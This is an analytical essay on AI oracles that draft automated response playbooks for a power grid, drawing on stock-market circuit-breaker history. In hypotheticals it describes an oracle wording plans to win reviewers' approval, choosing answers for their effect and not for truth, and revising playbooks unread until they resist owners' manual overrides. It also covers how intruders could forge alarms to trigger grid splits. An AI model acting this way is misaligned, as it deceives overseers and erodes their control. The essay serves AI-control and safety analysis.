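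Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, thought the market would probably have been fine without the March 2020 halts. Chen saw no obvious signs of a malfunction as the index approached the threshold. His view can't be tested, because we can't observe how the market would have behaved without the rule.

### The magnet effect

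A halt can also change how people behave before it happens. Traders who expect one may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that it can arise even if nobody panics or has secret information. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about a company's prospects. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares, and both groups adjust their holdings as news arrives. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to

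(1 − *α*) × *S*₀

where *S*₀ is the opening price and *α* is the permitted fall.

After the market closes, the optimists cannot sell shares to repay their loans if bad news arrives. They therefore have to repay before it closes by selling shares to the pessimists, so the price at closure depends only on what the pessimists think a share is worth. Suppose that optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90, and that optimists have 80% of the wealth. In an open market the price is the average of the two values weighted by wealth, or $98, but at closure it is $90. Optimists foresee this and sell as the price nears the threshold, which pushes it down further. If they had only half the wealth, the open-market price would be $95 and the prospect of closure would lower it by less.

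A regulator who sets a threshold using price records that predate the rule will therefore underestimate how often the threshold will halt trading. A grid operator could make the same mistake by relying on how often twenty substations reported an intrusion before anyone knew that such reports would split the network.

Trading in the model does not reopen after 15 minutes, so the model fits the 20% threshold better than the 7% one. It also starts from a market that already works well, so it can measure the harm a halt does but not the benefit of stopping a panic. Kodres notes that models in which some traders know more than others are more favorable to circuit breakers, and that statistical tests on futures have given mixed results.

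The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds evidence from trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, large falls became more likely and trading volume increased. This fits the model, but prices usually swing more during large falls, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the threshold caused it.

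The Working Group rejected the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% thresholds because prices continued to fall after the halts, which suggested that the market was finding a level unrelated to either threshold. But the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices reach a threshold, and a market that rushes to 7% can still fall to 9% after it reopens. Better evidence against the effect comes from 11 March 2020, when the index fell 6.07% and never reached 7%. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, but Kodres thought that prices had accelerated towards the threshold. The American evidence cannot settle the question, because there were only four halts and one of them came after a single second of trading.

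### 24 August 2015 and China's four-day rule

US share prices fell steeply at the opening on 24 August 2015, and the rule for individual securities paused trading more than a thousand times that day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Dealers value a fund using the prices of the shares it holds, but many of those shares had paused or not yet opened, so some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Each pause followed the rule, but together they made it harder to find the right prices. The market-wide rule did not halt trading, because the S&P 500 as officially calculated fell by less than 6%. Its publisher later began to calculate the index from prices on all exchanges combined. Moise (2023) found a similar problem in the COVID-19 crisis, when pauses in individual shares interfered with trading and fragmented the market.

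China's market-wide rule failed more clearly. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, and it reached the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, when the session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day, the fourth day it was in force.

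The thresholds were close together and the higher one ended trading for the day, so after the 15-minute halt, anyone who wanted to sell had a good reason to do so immediately. The US exchanges had identified the same fault after their 1997 halt. China's market was also more volatile, so a 5% fall was less exceptional there than in New York. Chen advises setting the threshold in proportion to normal volatility and looking for direct signs that the market has stopped working. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann similarly propose a halt that depends on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in their model.

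*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility and speculation. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that were rising towards their daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew sixfold when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Two rules that might work acceptably alone can therefore strengthen each other's side effects, and a reviewer who approves playbook entries one at a time would miss this.

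### Why a pause is easier to automate

Despite these faults, circuit breakers have the best record of the precedents for a playbook. Any trader can read the rule and prepare for it, whereas almost nobody but Eisenhower's commanders could check their orders. The trigger is a number that the processor recalculates every second, and people can verify afterwards that it was right. The rule has also operated in real crises, unlike the resolution plans of the large US banks.

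The response is also mild. A mistaken halt stops trading for 15 minutes and then ends automatically, so under the firing rule even a fairly unreliable trigger can be worthwhile. But the pause doesn't remove the reasons for selling. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest cumulative losses.

Stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically when its price falls by a set percentage, are much more dangerous in combination than trading halts. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models how such orders cascade. A small fall triggers the orders of the least tolerant holders, and their sales lower the price further, which triggers more orders. A trading halt breaks this loop by preventing sales. Splitting a power grid could start a similar cascade. If the split cuts a neighbouring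 company's links to its own substations, and that company's software treats lost links as intrusions, its playbook may call for splitting its network too.

The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on only five days between 1988 and 2020, but exchanges have been able to correct the rule because its results are public. They learned from these halts and from the near miss in 2010. They also get practice from pauses in individual shares, which are much more common, and from industry tests four times a year. A grid operator would have little to learn from besides drills.

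A pause can also return the decision to a person, as with the half-hour block on remote logins proposed earlier for unlisted events. Suppose that the block takes effect after six minutes and completely stops the intruder's progress. An attack that would have succeeded after ten minutes now succeeds after 40, which gives the duty manager, who needs 31 minutes, time to split the network first. More generally, if a pause of length *P* takes effect before the response window *W* closes, people who need a total time *H* can respond as long as

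*W* + *P* > *H*

With *P* at 30 minutes and *H* at 31, the manager can deal with any attack whose window is longer than six minutes. Consulting the oracle live takes 49 minutes, so it would work only for windows longer than 19 minutes, unless the operator extended the pause.

### When an adversary sets off the response

Deliberately causing a market-wide halt would be very expensive, because it would require pushing down an index of 500 large companies, probably by selling shares at a loss. Even in the thinly traded share simulated in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by only 2.6%. The Working Group also preferred an index to a single traded product because a burst of orders can distort one product's price. On 21 December 2020, such a burst moved the price of the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378.46 and most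 of the way back in less than a second.

Setting off the grid's playbook could take far fewer resources. An intruder who took control of a single server that collects the substations' alarms might be able to forge the twenty reports, and could then black out up to 5% of customers without touching the controls.

On the earlier figures, the automatic split was worth $160 million a century after allowing for accidental false alarms, and each false split cost $10 million. Sixteen forged alarms would therefore cancel a century's benefit. The limit of one split in 24 hours slows the intruder down, but the intruder could still trigger sixteen splits in sixteen days if the operator left the entry in force.

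The same limit can help an intruder who plans a real attack. Suppose the intruder forges an alarm at noon, and the duty manager finds nothing wrong and reconnects the network at two. The software cannot split the network again until noon the next day, so a real attack at three would trigger no automatic response. The market rule has a similar limit on 7% halts, but the 13% and 20% thresholds remain active. A grid operator could add another entry that relies on different evidence. After repeated forgeries, the company might also withdraw the playbook, or the duty manager might learn to ignore it.

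Keeping the threshold secret helps only against an intruder who wants to stay below it. If the software picks a threshold between 15 and 25 at random each day, an intruder who stops at nineteen substations has a 45% chance of setting off the response. An intruder who wants the network split can forge 25 reports, which is always enough to trigger it. Secrecy also prevents hospitals and neighbouring grids from preparing.

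The separately networked power meters proposed earlier help more, because their readings are harder to fake. The entry could require them to show breakers opening or voltages changing without an order. An intruder would then have to compromise both networks or cause a real disturbance to set off the split. Anyone able to do that could probably harm the grid without the playbook. But the software would have to wait for physical signs of an attack, which may use up most of the response window.

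Replacing the split with a block on remote logins reduces the damage a forgery can do. If each false block costs $50,000 in delayed work, sixteen would cost $800,000, compared with $160 million for sixteen false splits. But an intruder could still set off the block just before a storm, when engineers most need to control substations remotely, or wait half an hour for it to expire. The operator can keep a separate emergency line open for its engineers and let the duty manager extend the block. The block would not slow malicious software already inside the substations, because it needs no remote login. In that case, the manager would have no more time to decide than before.

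## Whether standing orders turn the oracle into an agent

After a login block, the duty manager decides what to do, but an automatic split goes ahead without a human decision at the time. Within six minutes of an intrusion, the grid operator's software carries out a plan that an oracle wrote. To an outsider, this may look like the independent AI that people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

The suspicion that standing orders turn the oracle into an agent could be right in two ways. The oracle might pursue goals through the plans it writes, or it might have no goals of its own but behave as an agent in combination with the approved playbook and the executor. Each possibility needs its own answer, because the whole system can be dangerous even if the oracle is honest, and the oracle can have goals even if the executor only looks up what the playbook says.

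### A test for goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

In their worked example, a mouse in the middle of three squares turns left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability, so turning right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and turning left gets it 30% of the time. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse has had the chance to learn this, it turns left.

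Two further checks show why a system adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. An agent also stops responding to the world when its choices have no effect, so if turning left or right no longer moves the mouse, it stops responding to where the cheese is.

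This last check matters most for a planning oracle. Without it, every good planning oracle would seem to be an agent, because any competent drafter will list different breakers if the network changes. Suppose the operator tells the oracle that nobody will ever read its draft, and then changes the network. Karnofsky's program, which scores actions and reports the best one, would still list different breakers, because it responds to facts about the network whether or not its report has any effect. An oracle that words its drafts to win approval would change the wording if reviewers became harder to reassure, but would stop adjusting it if it had no readers.

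### How training changes the answer

The result also depends on whether the test includes the process that made the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Likewise, an AI system that has finished learning by trial and error is generally not an agent under this definition unless its training is counted as part of the system.

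An oracle might keep using reassuring phrases even after someone tells it that nobody will read them. If we tested the oracle without considering how it was trained, it would look like the thermostat. But if trainers had rewarded it for reviewers' approval, reviewers with different tastes would have produced an oracle that used different phrases.

| What training rewards | Would different reviewers have led to different drafts? | What training favours |
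|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when nobody reads the answer | No | Accurate forecasts |
| Results in a simulator that assumes approval | No | Plans that work in the simulator |
| Reviewers' approval | Yes | Approval |
| Results after real reviewers adopt the plan | Yes | Results, with approval as a means |

LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI without goals, similarly argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training today's assistants to please people amounts to training them to care about the consequences of their outputs.

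Replacing the real reviewers with a model of them may not help. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop content-recommendation systems from nudging users towards extreme views. Designers would reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real clicks. If designers built this model from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and then the recommendations. The system could therefore still be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

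The same could happen if an oracle practises on simulated reviewers built from real reviewers' decisions, which is another reason to leave reviewers' reactions out of the simulation.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) shows that the test can give different verdicts on two versions of essentially the same causal model, depending on how the modeller writes it down. It also says the test is theoretical and can't be applied in practice. A grid operator could still try a crude version by requesting the same entry many times, sometimes describing the reviewers as strict and sometimes as lenient. It would be a warning sign if only the reassuring phrases changed. Consistent drafts would be weaker evidence of safety, because a capable oracle might realize it was being tested.

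### The table-driven agent

Even if the oracle has no goals, the whole arrangement might behave as an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes a very simple program that illustrates the point, the table-driven agent. It repeats three steps:

1. Add the latest observation to the history of everything observed so far.
2. Find that history in a table.
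3. Carry out the action listed next to it.

If the table has an action for every possible history, the program is complete and needs no further thinking. With *P* possible observations at each step and *T* steps, the table needs

*P* + *P*² + … + *P*ᵀ

rows. With 1.1 trillion possible patterns of substation alarms each minute, a table for ten minutes would need about 10¹²⁰ rows. Nobody could store such a table, let alone read it.

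A twelve-entry playbook is a small and crude part of this table. One entry can fill billions of rows, but it gives them all the same response, and most entries don't depend on what happened earlier.

The argument proves that writing decisions down in advance does not stop a system from behaving as an agent. If a playbook covered every history, approving it would give away as much control as switching on an AI that behaved the same way. The playbook could even include resistance to its owners, such as an instruction to reopen the breakers if staff close them by hand. The fact that a system only follows a text is therefore no defence of a playbook unless people know what is in the text.

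But the argument doesn't show that a short playbook is as dangerous as the full table, since approving a dozen entries that people have read delegates only a dozen decisions. It also doesn't show that anything in the system has goals. Russell and Norvig use "agent" for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which includes a thermostat. Under the stricter test, a lookup program is an agent only if its table has rows for adapting, such as a different response after two failed splits. Any such adaptation came from whoever filled in the table.

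Kenton and colleagues describe a closer parallel to an oracle and its executor. In a common design for systems that learn by trial and error, one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible action, and another, the actor, takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic aims only to predict accurately, and the actor aims only to follow the critic's advice. If a diagram treats the critic as the only agent, nothing in the system appears to be trying to affect the world, but a diagram of the two together shows a single agent that pursues the reward.

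An accurate adviser and an obedient follower can therefore together pursue a goal that neither has alone. The parallel with a playbook is incomplete, because the critic keeps learning from what happens and the actor consults it every time. Whether an oracle and executor do the same depends on how the company sets them up.

### A fixed text run by a simple program

In the simplest version of the grid example, the oracle drafts twelve entries, people approve them, and the company disconnects the oracle. A simple program then compares the sensor readings with the triggers. If a contractor rewires the network so that opening the twelve breakers helps the intruder, the program will still open them, so it fails the test for an agent in the same way as the thermostat.

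An attack can change how the program responds to later ones only through a review, which happens twice a year and needs a signature. The company, including its reviewers, is an agent, but it was one before it had a playbook. If the oracle hid a purpose in the playbook, the program would carry that out too, but it couldn't change tactics when people noticed.

### A text the oracle revises after each event

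Now suppose the oracle reads the log after each event and submits a revised playbook, which takes effect after 14 days unless the head of network operations objects. The executor is still a simple program. But if a contractor rewires the breakers, the oracle will list different ones after the first failed split. Together, the oracle, playbook and executor now adapt to the effects of their own actions, even if the oracle has no goals and only answers the question "What should the playbook say now?"

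The speed of this loop depends on how often entries are triggered. At the earlier rate of about three triggers in five years, the oracle would seldom revise the text. But if a mild entry, such as the login block, is triggered every week, the oracle makes 260 revisions in five years. Mild entries can therefore give it most of its opportunities to change the dangerous ones. The operator can prevent this by allowing each revision to change only the entry that was triggered.

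If each review takes a day, checking 52 revisions a year would take about a fifth of the owner's working time. The owner will probably leave many of them unread, and under the 14-day rule, silence counts as consent. One revision might lower the trigger from twenty substations to eighteen, and a later one might raise the limit from 5% of customers to 6%. After two years, the playbook could allow responses that nobody would have approved at the start.

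Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that users could turn even an AI designed to have no goals into an agent in this way, perhaps by accident. Their example is a loop like Tallinn's that also feeds new observations back to the AI.

### A trigger that asks the oracle

In a third version, the plan's text is fixed, but its trigger is the open condition "if the attack is serious". When an alarm sounds, the software describes the situation to the oracle, asks whether the attack is serious, and splits the network if the oracle answers yes. The oracle could respond to attacks that a precise trigger would miss, and it might also recognize that a faulty software update had caused all the alarms.

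The oracle now makes a judgment during the event, and nobody reviews it before the breakers open. How much control this gives the oracle depends on the limits in the entry. A yes-or-no answer every minute for an hour conveys 60 bits. Choosing all twelve entries from lists of 32 responses conveys the same amount, but people vetted those responses in advance. If the software may split the network only once in 24 hours, the hour has 61 possible outcomes, which is about 6 bits. If the oracle may choose any of the twelve responses, or none, every minute, it conveys about 222 bits.

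To apply the test for goals, suppose that a split would now help the intruder and that the oracle knows this. A truthful oracle would still say that the attack is serious, because it is, and the software would then carry out the harmful split. An oracle that denied the attack was serious in order to prevent the split would be choosing its answer for its effect. The operator might be grateful at the time, but could no longer treat the oracle's answers as reports.

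Even a truthful oracle would have to decide what counts as serious. It would be better to ask it for the probability of a blackout and write the threshold into the playbook. On the earlier figures, splitting is better than doing nothing if the chance that an attack is real exceeds 4.8%.

But a forecast that triggers a response can make itself wrong. Suppose the chance of a blackout is 60% without a split and 2% with one. A forecast of 60% makes the software split the network, which lowers the true figure to 2%, while a forecast of 2% triggers nothing and leaves the true figure at 60%, so no answer is accurate. The operator can avoid this by asking for the probability of a blackout if nobody splits the network, which is 60% whatever happens next.

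### When an oracle becomes a genie

A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. The oracle in the third version is in practice a genie, because "split the network if the attack is serious" is a command, and the oracle's answer is the last decision before the breakers open. It is a narrow genie, with one response and strict limits, but allowing it to choose among twelve responses makes it much broader. If the order had no expiry date and read "keep the network safe", the oracle would be close to a sovereign.

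The second version is harder to classify because a person can still stop each revision. The oracle is an adviser as long as the head of network operations reads the revisions and sometimes rejects them, but once every revision goes through unread, the oracle is carrying out a standing command with a 14-day delay.

According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought oracles, genies and sovereigns could each more or less imitate the others, so they don't differ in what they can ultimately do. An oracle imitates a genie if someone always carries out its answers, and a genie imitates an oracle if it is only commanded to answer questions. He saw the three types as different approaches to controlling an AI, and he considered the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one. A genie might describe its plan before acting. A playbook resembles such a preview, but it is given months ahead and in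 conditional form.

The post classifies AI systems by how far they act on preferences and how much say people have while the system runs. A playbook reduces people's say during an attack without necessarily giving the system any preferences. The post calls systems with no preferences and little human say autonomous tools, and notes that they seem plausible only for tasks where designers can settle nearly everything in advance. A fixed playbook fits that description, but the other two versions give the oracle decisions that the designers could not settle.

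### Pressure to remove people

A company might start with a fixed text and drift towards the other versions. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition pushes in this direction. The argument uses Amdahl's law. If people account for a share *h* of a process's total time, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program whose human overseer causes half of the delay can become at most twice as fast. In the grid example, querying the oracle, understanding the answer, deciding and passing on the order take 44 of the 49 minutes, so instant sensors and breakers would make the live chain only 1.11 times as fast.

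People also lose the skills they need to check a machine. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking, and cites signs that work pressure was leading the overseers of American military drones to approve decisions without checking them. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now mainly prepare opening moves and the machine makes the decisions during play, which reverses the roles in a playbook drafted by an oracle.

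Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An oracle that could open a breaker and watch the result would learn things about the network that aren't in the logs. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument is about performance, and a company might reasonably accept a somewhat worse plan from an oracle that never touches the network.

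The economic argument applies better to trading than to electricity. A regional grid company doesn't lose customers to a rival whose software reacts a minute sooner, and a regulator can require it to keep a person involved. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change, but expects the pressure to remain. For a grid, most of that pressure would come from attackers. If better tools cut the time an attack needs from 40 minutes to seven, a response that takes eight minutes with the control-room operator's check would come too late.

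A fixed playbook relieves some of this pressure because people can act quickly without making a new decision. The pressure returns when an attack matches no entry, or when the plan has people consult the oracle again, as the short post *Tools want to become agents* warns.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to be a very capable system with no goals. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way that worries them. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and strictly limits the actions. One component generates explanations of the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Since each question has only one correct probability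 given the data and the starting assumptions, a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect.

They concede that self-fulfilling forecasts could still leave such a system a choice. If a warning of a power shortage would cause one by leading everyone to charge their batteries at once, either the warning or a reassuring forecast could come true if issued. A system trained only for accuracy would in effect choose between them.

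The later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by having code outside the predictor choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, using explicit rules that people can audit. Engineers also label most of the training text as claims that somebody made, not as facts. The predictor should then treat a sentence that expresses a wish as evidence about whoever wrote it, not as something to imitate.

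The central rule is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Engineers may record those events as data for a later training run, but may not use them to choose between versions of the predictor. For example, the predictor may learn from a power grid's logs that an attempt to split the grid failed, but the company may not choose one version over another because its plans led to fewer blackouts. The rule would therefore prohibit buyers from choosing an oracle by its results, which is an ordinary way to buy software. A single choice between two suppliers would probably do little harm, but an industry that repeatedly kept whichever oracle got the best results would be training oracles on the consequences of their answers.

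The paper also proves a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To use invented figures, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous at any level of error, and training could make them at most 1,000 times as common, the probability would be no more than one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training doesn't directly reward them. It doesn't measure either quantity in a working system, and it sets requirements for the labelling step but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

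If the design works, it gives a good answer to the worry about the oracle's own goals, but it doesn't settle how the whole arrangement behaves. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into the surrounding code, and their guarantee doesn't cover the safety of agents built this way. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or inputs designed to mislead the predictor. An intruder who can write to the logs the oracle reads could supply such inputs.

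Their code includes a guardrail. The predictor estimates the harm that an answer or action would cause, and the system withholds it if the risk is too high. A grid operator could let the oracle veto a split in the same way. This is safer than letting the oracle order one, because a wrong veto leaves the operator where it would have been without a playbook. But an oracle with hidden goals could still use its veto to let an attack through.

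### A plan compared with a feedback loop

Some defenders of oracles argue that a system that only outputs a plan is much less worrying than one in a feedback loop. A powerful agent is dangerous because it chooses actions that will bring about an outcome even when people try to prevent it. A truthful oracle chooses its answers by a standard that doesn't depend on how people use them. If staff override a step they think is mistaken, a fixed plan can't work around them. But an oracle that revises the plan after each event might list the override as a cause of failure and propose locking the manual controls.

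This reply is largely right for a short plan, but the table-driven agent shows its limit. A long enough plan could include responses to every attempt to stop it, which would make it as persistent as a feedback loop even though the oracle receives no feedback. A plan can also contain a program. If a company asks an oracle what software to install in its control room and installs the answer, that software may be an agent, even though the oracle only wrote text. The reply therefore works only for plans that reviewers can read in full and that an executor can follow without using judgment.

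### Keeping the oracle advisory

Each choice that keeps the oracle in an advisory role makes the playbook slower or leaves more cases uncovered.

| Design choice | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score drafts on the assumption that people adopt them | Rewards for persuading reviewers | Plans may overlook human reactions that matter |
| Allow only listed actions, not programs | An executor that makes its own judgments | No responses that need fresh calculation during an attack |
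| Let approvals lapse unless somebody signs | Revisions that nobody has read | Gaps in coverage when a review is late |
| Revise the text twice a year, not after each event | A fast feedback loop | An entry can stay wrong for six months |
| Page the owner when no entry matches | Decisions by the oracle in unlisted cases | 49 minutes or more for a response to an unlisted attack |
| Let the control-room operator judge whether an attack is real | Decisions by the oracle during an attack | Two minutes, which is too slow for response windows between six and eight minutes |

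The first five choices matter even if the oracle is honest, because they also limit the damage from its mistakes. A company under attack is most likely to reconsider the last choice. Suppose the oracle could make the operator's check in one minute instead of two, allowing a timely response to 95% of real attacks instead of 90%, while still letting through 30% of false alarms. On the earlier figures, the net benefit would be $178 million a century with the oracle making the check, compared with $168 million with the operator. Keeping a person in that role would therefore cost an average of $100,000 a year, plus wages.

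If attacks became too fast for the operator ever to check in time, the company could fall back on the fixed trigger, which was worth $160 million a century. Letting the oracle judge would then add at most $18 million and make it a genie.
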